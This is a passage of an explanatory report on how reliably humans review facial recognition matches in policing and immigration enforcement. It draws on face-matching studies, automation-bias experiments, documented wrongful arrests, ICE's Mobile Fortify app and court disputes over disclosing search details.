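People recognise faces they know from almost any picture, which makes them overrate their ability with faces they don't know. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked British volunteers to sort 40 photographs into piles, one for each person. The photographs showed two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each. The typical volunteer made seven or eight piles. Dutch volunteers, who knew the two women's faces, usually made two.

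*Verification of Face Identities From Images Captured on Video* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 1999) tested a task similar to a police reviewer's. British volunteers saw a good-quality still from a video and ten photographs taken the same day, and had to say which of the ten, if any, showed the person in the still. They were wrong about 30% of the time, and when the right person was absent they often picked somebody anyway.

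Those ten faces came from a small pool of people, whereas police software picks the closest likenesses from millions.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how often people make mistakes when they review the matches such software proposes. The study used a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. For each applicant, the system lists the most similar faces from a large database of passport photographs, and the reviewer decides whether any of them is the applicant under another name. Students got more than half of the adult cases wrong and more than 60% of those involving children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

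The test used passport photographs, with even light and faces looking straight at the camera. Reviewers who work from a shop's CCTV have less detail to compare. But passport officers see very few frauds in a normal day, and a police reviewer may spend more time on a serious crime than a volunteer spends on a test question. For these reasons, the error rates don't apply directly to police work. The finding about practice is more transferable. Years of reviewing candidate lists did not by themselves make anyone better at it, probably because reviewers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong.

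### Examiners and algorithms

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared specialists, untrained people and software on 20 pairs of photographs chosen to be hard for both people and computers. The 184 human participants rated each pair from +3 (certain it showed the same person) to −3 (certain it didn't). They included forensic facial examiners, who write detailed reports for courts; facial reviewers, who do quicker comparisons to produce leads; and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces. The professionals had up to three months and could use their own tools.

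The score in the table is the chance that someone rates a random pair of face images showing the same person higher than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

| Group or algorithm | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
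| First algorithm from 2017 | 0.85 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Second algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

Specialists are much better than untrained people at matching faces, so the Home Office is right that a trained reviewer helps. But individual scores varied widely. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, although a test of 20 pairs is too short to rank individuals precisely.

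The researchers also averaged one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm. The combination was more accurate than the algorithm alone or two examiners together. People and software make different mistakes, so each can cancel some of the other's errors. This result is the best experimental support for having a human in the process, but it depends on the examiner rating the pair without knowing the algorithm's rating. Police reviewers always know that the software rated a face as similar, because they only see faces it has put on the list.

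Reviewers described as "trained" may have had very different amounts of training. *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) examined 11 courses for police, security and intelligence staff and tested people before and after four of them, which lasted from an hour to three days. The short courses made no difference to accuracy, and the longer ones produced modest and inconsistent gains, yet 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A short course may therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Examiners train for months or years, including supervised casework, and some of their advantage may come from who chooses to do the job.

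Some staff with access to face search tools haven't had even short training. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the FBI had recommended a course to staff who used one outside face search service, but only 10 of the 196 with access had taken it.

### How a machine's answer affects the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured a form of it in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* by asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label giving an earlier decision, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or another human.

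The labels moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. It made no difference whether the volunteers were told a label came from a human or a computer, although they said they trusted people less. They could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, so they hadn't stopped looking carefully. The labels changed how much similarity they needed before they called two faces a match.

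Showing a reviewer a "same person" label is like lowering the match threshold. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 80% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If scores follow bell curves and the label lowers the reviewer's standard by half a standard deviation, the reviewer will accept about 91% of correct candidates and 37% of wrong ones. Nearly twice as many wrong candidates get through, even though the reviewer is just as attentive.

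A 2025 experiment came closer to a police search. Each of 149 volunteers compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. In one version, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. In the other, they randomly assigned biographical details, such as a record of similar crimes. Volunteers thought the candidate with the high score or the criminal record looked most like the perpetrator, and they most often misidentified the one with the criminal record. The volunteers weren't examiners, but police galleries consist largely of arrest photographs and detectives usually look up candidates' records, so the conditions for this error are normal in police work.

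Reviewers can also overrule the software when it is right. In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), volunteers advised by a very accurate simulated system did better than volunteers without it, but such mistakes made them less accurate than the system would have been alone. As software improves, reviewers will have fewer errors to catch, and those that remain will involve the most convincing lookalikes.

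### What the inspectorate found

HMICFRS examined retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency. CaraComp reports that it found investigators who didn't know that results were only intelligence, users who uploaded blurred and crowded images, and officers who relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Police did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. Forces also held custody photographs that they should have deleted, so some of the people exposed to a false match should not have been in the gallery.

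*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) describes audits by the Information Commissioner's Office in which police forces complied less well with data protection rules in retrospective searches than in live ones. Retrospective search is far older, but live search has had most of the publicity and lawsuits.

In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to adopt a rule that officers should search any suitable images before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). That advice makes sense if human review works, since an unsearched image may be a victim's only lead, but more searches also give reviewers more wrong matches to reject.

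With this many searches, even a small error rate matters. If 74% of 291,341 searches returned a possible match, reviewers had results from about 216,000 searches to check, or nearly 600 a day. Nobody has published how often reviewers wrongly accept a stranger, but if half of those searches returned only strangers and reviewers accepted a match in 1 of every 100, they would pass on about 1,100 wrong names a year.

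Scotland offers the best available hint that reviewers reject most of what they see. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%. If the software returned candidates as often there as in England and Wales, reviewers rejected or failed to confirm 36 of every 37 results. The comparison is rough, because 24 of the 81 came from a separate database of child abuse images and many of the probe images were poor. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 81 were the wrong person, or how many correct matches the reviewers rejected.

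### From a wrong candidate to an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security contractor for the shop watched the CCTV recording and sent it to the police. An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a still from it, and the software returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. The examiner's report carried a warning, in capital letters, that it was not probable cause for an arrest. Kashmir Hill described what followed in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020).

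Detroit detectives put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed the line-up to the security contractor, who had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the same video that the software had searched. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. When a detective showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show the difference. He later worked out that at the time of the theft he had been driving home from work, and had posted a video from the car. No detective had looked for an alibi before the arrest.

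In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a railway platform in St Louis and left him with a brain injury. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) reconstructed the case in the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI*. In 2021, after months without a suspect, a transit police detective ran a facial recognition search on a still from blurry footage, in which the attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, and the detective picked out Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection with the place and no history of violence.

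St Louis barred officers from basing a decision on a facial recognition search alone. For a second piece of evidence, the detective showed photographs to the victim, who had said that he remembered almost nothing. This gave the case an eyewitness on paper, but body-camera footage showed that the victim had first chosen somebody else and that officers had then steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024 after a judge refused to admit the identification.

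In 2025, a woman with a fake military identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. A facial recognition search of the CCTV pictures led a detective to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. His corroboration consisted of comparing the pictures with her driving licence and social media. He wrote that she appeared to be the suspect, judging by her face, build and hair.

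Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before anyone took her to North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. According to WDAY, the Fargo broadcaster that broke the story, police first interviewed her after she had been in jail for five months. Her lawyer provided bank records showing that she was buying cigarettes and pizza in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the case, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and car because she couldn't pay her bills from jail.

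In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton and held him for nearly ten hours. A retrospective facial recognition search had returned him as a match in Thames Valley Police's investigation of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he had never been. Choudhury, whose family is South Asian, told the Guardian that the man in the footage looked years younger and had lighter skin, and that they had little in common besides curly hair. His photograph was in the gallery because police had arrested him in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack.

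The force said officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment of the footage, after the facial recognition match. It probably meant to reassure people that no computer had decided to arrest him. Its explanation also means that either both stages of human review in the British procedure took place and failed, or only one took place.

In all four cases, the second piece of evidence was another judgement that the candidate looked like the person in the picture. Police could also have checked a fact unrelated to the face, through a phone call, a bank statement or a question about where the suspect had been that day. Such a check would have taken little effort compared with the harm of a mistaken arrest.

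### Why a line-up adds so little

A face search picks out suspects because they look like the culprit. An innocent suspect found this way may well be the best likeness in a photo line-up, so an honest witness will tend to pick him. In an ordinary investigation, police suspect someone for other reasons, such as his fingerprints or a quarrel with the victim. If he is innocent, he will resemble the culprit only by chance, and the witness has no special reason to choose him over the other faces.

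Suppose that witnesses pick a guilty suspect half of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, an identification is ten times as likely when the suspect is guilty. If they pick an innocent lookalike 25% of the time, it is only twice as likely. Starting from even odds of guilt, the chance that an identified suspect is innocent is one in 11 in the first case and one in three in the second. These percentages are invented, but an identification is weaker evidence when the police found the suspect by searching for similar faces.

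An officer's comparison of the CCTV still with the candidate's photograph has even less value as separate evidence, because it uses the same two images as the software. An identification by a shop employee who has only watched the recording has the same weakness. A line-up can also damage otherwise good evidence, because a witness who has studied an innocent man's photograph may later remember his face as the culprit's and sincerely say so in court.

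Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020), in recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society, advise police not to put a suspect in a line-up until they have evidence-based grounds for the suspicion. They also advise that the officer running the line-up should not know which photograph is the suspect's. Gatlin's line-up clearly broke the second rule. Following that rule would not have helped Williams, because the contractor could pick the lookalike without prompting.

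The New York police, whose rules are unusually detailed, also arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert. In early 2025 a woman reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her in Manhattan. A face search on grainy footage returned Williams as a possible match, and she picked him out of a photo line-up. She had described a man about five foot six and 160 pounds, but Williams is six foot two and weighed about 230. Phone location data put him miles away, yet he spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case that summer.

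In Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. The Jacksonville sheriff's office's software returned a 93% match with Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Witnesses then picked him from a set of photographs. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. A score like that might sway a detective, as the random scores swayed the volunteers in the 2025 experiment.

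### The known cases and the rest

As of January 2025, MacMillan and colleagues counted eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face search. They judged that police could have ruled out most of the eight with basic work, such as checking alibis and comparing tattoos. The cases of Trevis Williams, Dillon, Lipps and Choudhury have since become public, bringing the total to at least 12. The true number is certainly higher, but nobody knows by how much.

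A wrongful arrest becomes known only if the suspect learns that a search took place, the charges collapse, and somebody tells a reporter or a lawyer. Police may not log the search, or may report the match only as an identification by an investigator. Some people accept a plea deal for a minor offence instead of waiting in jail for a trial. Others can't prove where they were, as Williams did with a video, Lipps with bank records and Trevis Williams with his phone. Without such evidence, an innocent person looks the same as any other suspect who denies the crime.

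The Post's reporters asked more than 100 departments for records, and only 23 had detailed ones to share. Of those, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face search without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Such an arrest isn't necessarily of the wrong person, but there is no count of these arrests, and only 12 errors are known. Defenders of the technology sometimes divide the known errors by the total number of searches, which gives only a minimum for the error rate.

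### Making the check stronger

A blind second review would remove many wrong candidates. The second reviewer would get the probe and several candidates without learning which one, if any, the first reviewer had chosen. Suppose that 1,000 searches return candidate lists, of which 300 include the right person and 700 contain only strangers. A reviewer who accepts the right person from 90% of the first group and a stranger from 20% of the second passes on 270 correct names and 140 wrong ones. If two such reviewers have to agree and make their mistakes independently, they pass on 243 correct names and 28 wrong ones.

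The two reviewers' mistakes won't be fully independent, because some strangers look enough like the person in the probe to fool almost anyone. If 10% of the lists contain such a face and the other mistakes are independent, two reviewers pass on about 78 wrong names, compared with 28 if all their mistakes were independent. That is still a large improvement over one reviewer, though 27 leads are lost. A second reviewer who knows which face the first one picked will catch fewer wrong names, because that knowledge has the same effect as the labels in Howard's experiment.

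Evidence that doesn't depend on the face can reveal a wrong match even when the suspect looks exactly like the culprit. Detroit adopted a rule requiring such evidence in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest somebody based solely on a face search or a line-up that follows directly from one. Before putting a person found by a search in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers in the technology's limits and to review earlier cases in which a search had led to an arrest warrant.

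In a live search, an officer can ask the person for identification before doing anything else, whereas in a retrospective case the police often first meet the suspect when they arrest them. This check is probably why none of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in a year led to an arrest. Even so, in February 2024 officers outside London Bridge station held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime worker whom the system had misidentified, for around half an hour, although he showed them identity documents.

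Where police find other evidence, a face search can solve crimes that would otherwise remain unsolved. The *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025), a British government booklet, describes a woman who reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him 48 hours later. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him. An older Home Office factsheet with the same title (2023) credits the technology with helping to solve a murder at a Coventry nightclub, and says it can identify someone in minutes instead of about fourteen days. The Home Office now says facial recognition helps catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year.

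These are selected successes, and the department doesn't report how many leads were wrong. Facial recognition still helped, because few reviewers would have thought to compare a CCTV frame with one particular photograph from 14 years earlier. Requiring other evidence loses little of that benefit in cases like these, because a burglar who has left 79 crime scenes has usually also left property, phone records or fingerprints. The requirement hinders police most in crimes where the picture is the only evidence, such as a quick theft from a shop.

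In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) takes the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate. Better review can't resolve that objection, which concerns the power to identify anybody, but it can address wrongful arrests if departments accept running fewer searches and possibly missing some suspects. Detroit's searches fell to nine in 2025, and the city has not said how many thieves its detectives would have found by running more.

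## Use by intelligence, immigration and military agencies

Most known wrongful arrests from facial recognition came to light because prosecutors brought a charge and then had to drop it. Immigration officers, soldiers and intelligence agencies can stop, hold or deport people without charging them. Those people may never learn that software picked them out, and no defence lawyer asks for the candidate list or the match score.

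An agency may not notice when it misidentifies someone. A detective who arrests the wrong person may learn of the mistake when the suspect produces an alibi, but an intelligence officer who attaches a stranger's face to a file may get no such correction. An agency that knows of no errors may have very accurate software, or it may have no way of detecting them.

### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that can search for a match to a face photographed in the street. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from a leaked email with instructions to use it on people officers couldn't identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

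The app sends the photograph to the Traveler Verification Service, which belongs to the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and is normally used on travellers. Finklea and colleagues explain that the service compares a live photograph with a gallery, and that an official checks the traveller by hand if it finds no match. At a departure gate, the gallery can be as small as the passenger list.

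On the street, the gallery may be vastly larger. The government databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). If the software wrongly matched one in five billion pairs of strangers, a search for someone not in a gallery of 300 passengers would return a stranger about once in 17 million searches. With a gallery of 1.2 billion images, about 21% of such searches would return a stranger. The real rate depends on the threshold and on how many of those images each search covers.

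If the face search finds nothing, officers can scan the person's fingerprints with the phone, according to a privacy analysis by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies. This order is a weakness because fingerprints are better evidence of identity than a face, and after a false face match the officer may never take the fingerprints that would have exposed the error.

People can't refuse the photograph, and DHS keeps it for 15 years even if it matches nobody. This seriously intrudes on privacy, but an auditor could also use the original probe images to rerun the searches. British police forces delete most of their probe images after a live search.

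DHS told 404 Media in October 2025 that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". A few months later, its *AI Use Case Inventory* listed Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app, as deployed and "high-impact". The inventory was also the first official confirmation that NEC supplies the app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. NEC also makes the NeoFace software that London's police use, but the British test of that software can't be used to judge the phone app's accuracy.

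### Two names for one woman

The best evidence of how Mobile Fortify performs comes from a lawsuit over arrests without warrants. On 30 October 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, detained a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-. One officer photographed her and ran the picture through the app. It returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person.

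Those details come from federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026, as described in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The judge noted that the officers had only possible matches and would have needed fingerprints to be certain. The app had matched one woman's face to two identities, so at least one match was wrong, unless she was in the database under two names.

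404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports testimony from a CBP official about what appears to be the same arrest, and states that both names were incorrect. It also reports that ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate.

If ICE officers follow that advice, they will ignore some of the best evidence that the app has made a mistake. The people most at risk include citizens whose photographs are not in the databases, because any match for them is wrong. Even a correct match can mislead officers, because the records it returns may be out of date. These can include immigration judges' decisions, such as deportation orders, according to Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group.

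ICE had used the app about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If one scan in 100 had returned the wrong person, there would have been 1,000 wrong matches. Nobody outside the agency knows whether the true number is far lower or higher, and the Oregon testimony covers only one case.

The court might never have heard that testimony. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, ICE moved the woman to Washington State on the day it arrested her and released her a few days later, after her lawyers went to court. The judge kept the case going despite her release and ordered the officers involved to appear in person.

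In February Kasubhai barred ICE from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless an officer had first judged that the person was likely to escape. The government argued that new ICE guidance had already dealt with the problem, and has appealed. *Judge cites Eugene detainee's testimony in finding ICE not compliant* (Adame, 2026) reported that in November the judge found officers were not complying with the order. The ruling concerns the legality of the arrests, and no court has yet measured the app's accuracy. Every 30 days ICE must report the circumstances of each warrantless arrest in Oregon, and those reports could reveal more cases in which a scan led to an arrest.

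DHS has extended face scanning to local police who help with immigration enforcement. One app, which 404 Media reported in November 2025, shows the officer an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who sees only that instruction can't compare two photographs, which is the human check that British and New York police rely on. About 1,300 police agencies take part in the programme that lets local officers make immigration arrests, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

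### Gaza

*Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (Sheera Frenkel, New York Times, 2024) describes a programme that Israel had not disclosed, based mostly on accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. They said the military first used facial recognition to look for hostages taken on 7 October 2023, then to find people with suspected ties to Hamas. The military put cameras at checkpoints on roads that Palestinians were using to flee the fighting.

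Part of the software came from Corsight, which also supplies Essex Police. One officer said it struggled with grainy footage and hidden faces, and at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. The complaint about footage and hidden faces fits the British tests, in which Corsight's software did far worse in Chelmsford than on sunny street footage. The claim about false matches is harder to assess without the threshold, the size of the gallery or the number of people scanned.

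Officers also uploaded photographs of known people to Google Photos and used its face search, which they found better at matching partly hidden faces. Google designed the service for sorting family pictures and can change it at any time, so an investigator probably couldn't repeat one of these searches later.

The best-known case is the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained at a checkpoint in November 2023 as he was trying to leave Gaza with his family. Israel acknowledged at the time that it had questioned and released him, citing intelligence about contacts between civilians and terrorist organisations. Abu Toha said that soldiers called him by his full name, that interrogators beat him, and that he was told on his release that his detention had been a mistake. Three Israeli intelligence officials told Frenkel that a camera had identified him and that he was on a wanted list.

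If those accounts are right, the software put the correct name to his face, which a test would count as a success, and the error was in the list. Officers said that somebody in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, and that his file held no specific intelligence to support this. For people in Gaza, the accuracy of the list may therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the match, and outsiders can check neither. The Israeli military declined to discuss its operational and intelligence capabilities.

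### The trial at Holyhead

Britain's Home Office has been much more open about its use of live facial recognition for immigration enforcement. In November 2025 it tried the technology at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland, using watchlists of up to 4,868 people. It published the results of each deployment in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). The system scanned 7,512 faces and produced two alerts. Both were correct, and one led to an arrest or another formal outcome.

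The target was a false alert rate of 0.1%, or one in 1,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. The trial is good evidence that the system met the target, since it produced no false alerts and a system that only just met the target would have produced seven or eight. But the target was loose, and by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,500. The last column below is for a hypothetical port with two million passengers a year.

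| True false alert rate | Chance of no false alerts in 7,512 faces | False alerts a year at the imagined port |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 5% | 800 |
| 1 in 57,000 | 88% | 35 |
| 1 in 650,000 | 99% | 3 |

The trial's results don't distinguish between the last two systems, and the trial could have missed the problem with the second. The two correct alerts provide even less evidence. If three in four of the system's alerts were wrong, two alerts would still both be correct about 6% of the time.

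The Home Office had planned to record anonymous demographic data for any false alert, but there were none, so it published no demographic information. Without the demographic mix of the passengers and of the people on the watchlist, false alerts would have been as hard to interpret as London's.

The department returned to Holyhead in February 2026 and scanned another 2,752 faces, again with no false alerts. For two deployments that month, its table lists no alerts but one intervention and one arrest or other outcome each. Either officers picked those people out without the software, which may have missed them, or the table contains an error.

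### The case for secrecy

Agencies argue that disclosing details of a system helps people evade it, and some details clearly could. A smuggler who knew that the software ignored faces narrower than 60 pixels, or often failed on side views, could keep his distance from the camera or turn his head. Intelligence agencies have another reason for secrecy, because revealing which photographs are in a gallery could expose the person who supplied them.

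Other details are of little use to an evader. Someone who knows that a threshold is 0.64 can't work out their own score without the software, the watchlist photograph and a picture from the camera. An overall error rate is even less useful. The Home Office published the 0.64 threshold for Holyhead, along with the number of cameras, the size of the watchlist and the times of past deployments. It evidently thought the risk acceptable, because it returned to the port and used the same threshold.

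Intelligence agencies could also have their systems tested without releasing secret data. NIST already publishes error rates measured on photographs that it never releases. A laboratory with security-cleared staff could do the same for an intelligence agency by running mated and non-mated searches on the agency's real gallery. The public would have to trust the laboratory, but would get error rates for the software, gallery and threshold that the agency uses. DHS seems to have been less strict about testing. A report covered in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* cites documents showing that the department conditionally approved facial recognition tools despite questions about whether anyone had tested them adequately.

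Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, can see records that outsiders can't, but they depend on the department to tell them which systems it uses. DHS initially left 66 uses of AI out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inspector general's office flagged the omission in February 2025. A year later, Inspector General Cuffari (2026) told senators who had written to him that an audit would address a number of their questions.

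In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, and members of a congressional committee demanded that DHS explain the app's legal basis, as 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* reported. Lawmakers can get statements this way, but they can't easily test them. ICE called the app's results definitive, but it took sworn testimony in Oregon to reveal that an officer was unsure whether the app had found the right woman. A protective order let the two sides exchange confidential material that they could use only in that case.

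ICE could measure its own error rate without revealing anything about its methods. Officers would take fingerprints from a random sample of people the app had matched and compare them with those on the record it returned for each person. If 20 out of 1,000 people's fingerprints did not match the record, the false match rate among those results would be about 2%, give or take one point. The sample would have to include people whom officers let go, because a check limited to detainees would miss anyone released because of a wrong match. Officers would therefore have to fingerprint some people they had no other reason to hold. Deleting the prints after the comparison would reduce that intrusion, but an auditor could then check only the totals.

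## Checking a past match: records, disclosure and courts

A defendant may not be able to check a match until years after the search. By then police may have updated the software, deleted the video and added thousands of photographs to the gallery. In two New Jersey prosecutions that reached appeals courts, defendants asked for details of the search and received little more than lists of candidates.

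### What it takes to repeat a search

Suppose in 2024 a camera films a man stealing a laptop from a café. A police analyst picks a frame, crops and brightens it, and searches two million custody photographs. The software returns 20 faces. The man later charged ranks third with a score of 0.71, behind two men with 0.74 and 0.73, and the 20th face scores 0.66. The analyst passes on his name, and a witness picks him out of a line-up. In 2026 his lawyer hires an expert.

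To repeat the search, the expert needs the original and edited frames, a working copy of the same software version, the threshold and list length, and either a copy of the gallery or a log of every photograph police added or deleted. To check what police did with the result, the expert also needs the full candidate list with its scores and the reviewers' notes.

If the analyst's edited image is missing, the expert can crop and brighten the original in 200 plausible ways and search with each version. If the defendant appears in the top 20 results in 190 of those searches, the editing hardly mattered, but if he appears in only 15, the match depended on the analyst's choices. If only the edited image survives, the expert can repeat the search exactly but can't tell what the editing changed.

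Without the old software version, the expert can't test whether the 2024 result is reproducible, but can still gather evidence about whether it was right. If a newer, more accurate version ranks the defendant 900th and scores someone else far above everyone else, there is good reason to doubt that he was the thief, whatever the old version returned. If the newer version ranks him first, that supports the match only weakly, because two versions can confuse the same lookalikes.

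The expert can partly work out missing settings from the candidate list. A list of exactly 20 faces suggests a fixed length, and a lowest score of 0.66 means any threshold was 0.66 or lower.

If the gallery is lost but police kept the candidates' photographs, the expert can usually still recompute all 20 scores, because most products calculate a score from two templates alone. Everyone who outranked the defendant is already on the list. Without the gallery, though, the expert can't check whether the software missed somebody, for example because it never made a usable template from his photograph.

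The candidate list may matter most to the defence. Here the scores are close together and the defendant's doesn't stand out. This is common when the right person isn't in the gallery, although a poor image can also lower the right person's score to the level of the strangers' scores. The list also includes two men whom the software rated as more similar to the thief than the defendant was. If police kept only the defendant's photograph and the expert can't rerun the search, nobody can identify those two men.

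If the reviewers' notes are missing, the expert can show the 20 faces to new examiners who know nothing about the case. If none of them picks the defendant, the analyst's choice looks doubtful. But the expert can't learn whether the analyst had seen the defendant's criminal record, information that swayed volunteers in one experiment.

### Repeating a search does not validate the method

If the expert reruns the search and gets the same 20 faces, police have reported the software's output accurately. The defendant may still be the wrong person, because the same software will normally repeat its mistakes. To find out how reliable a match is, testers have to run the whole process on cases where they already know who the person is.

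Suppose a laboratory runs searches on 300 frames of people in the gallery and 300 of people who aren't, using cameras like the café's, and police analysts review the results in their usual way. The analysts name the right person in 180 of the first 300 searches and the wrong person in 45 of the second 300. Suppose also that they never name the wrong person when the right one is in the gallery. If half of real searches are for people in the gallery, 80% of the names the analysts pass on are correct. If only one in ten is, the figure falls to 31%. Repeating the café search would not reveal either percentage.

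Testers have to include the reviewers, because small errors add up over a long list. Lerer (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, filed for New Jersey's public defender, cites a calculation by the US National Academies. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of strangers has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one from a list of 50. For a list of 20, the chance is about 18%. (Both figures assume that the mistakes are independent.)

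Kinsey argued in *Written Statement of K Kinsey* that NIST's results don't validate American police systems, and that nobody had published tests of those systems on the photographs police search. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, wants Congress to have NIST use surveillance images to test the algorithms that companies actually sell to police.

### The Arteaga case

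On 29 November 2019, a man hit a shop employee in West New York, New Jersey, with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still to the state's intelligence centre, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). An investigator there found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw video to the NYPD, where a detective took a new still, searched the department's databases and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

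The victim and the shop's manager both picked Arteaga out of photo line-ups. The manager hadn't been there for the robbery, but she believed she had met the robber on an earlier visit, and she had watched the footage two or three times.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items. Prosecutors supplied two: the matched photograph with its score, and the top ten candidates. Many of the results showed two candidate lists for one probe, so the NYPD may have used two products or two databases. The defence's expert said that without the other items, nobody could consider the results scientifically replicable.

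The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the NYPD was outside the prosecutors' control and that the search had produced only a photograph resembling the robber. The appeal court reversed this in June 2023. It held that the NYPD was part of the prosecution team because it had run the search at the prosecution's request. The judges also noted that the search could affect the line-ups, because one built around a mistaken match "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". They ordered prosecutors to provide the other 11 items but declined to exclude the witnesses' identifications.

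Arteaga never received the items. Prosecutors said they couldn't provide them, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory* (2024). After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. His plea is therefore weak evidence that he was the robber, and no expert has tested the match.

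Even if prosecutors had complied, the defence might not have been able to repeat the search. The 13 items included the software's version number and source code, but not a working copy, the threshold or the list length. An expert couldn't reproduce a single score from the source code alone. The code contains the instructions for running a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends mostly on the millions of numbers it learned in training. The defence also asked which "nodal points" on the face the system measured. Older programs measured such points, but a modern template has no equivalent.

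### Source code and trade secrets

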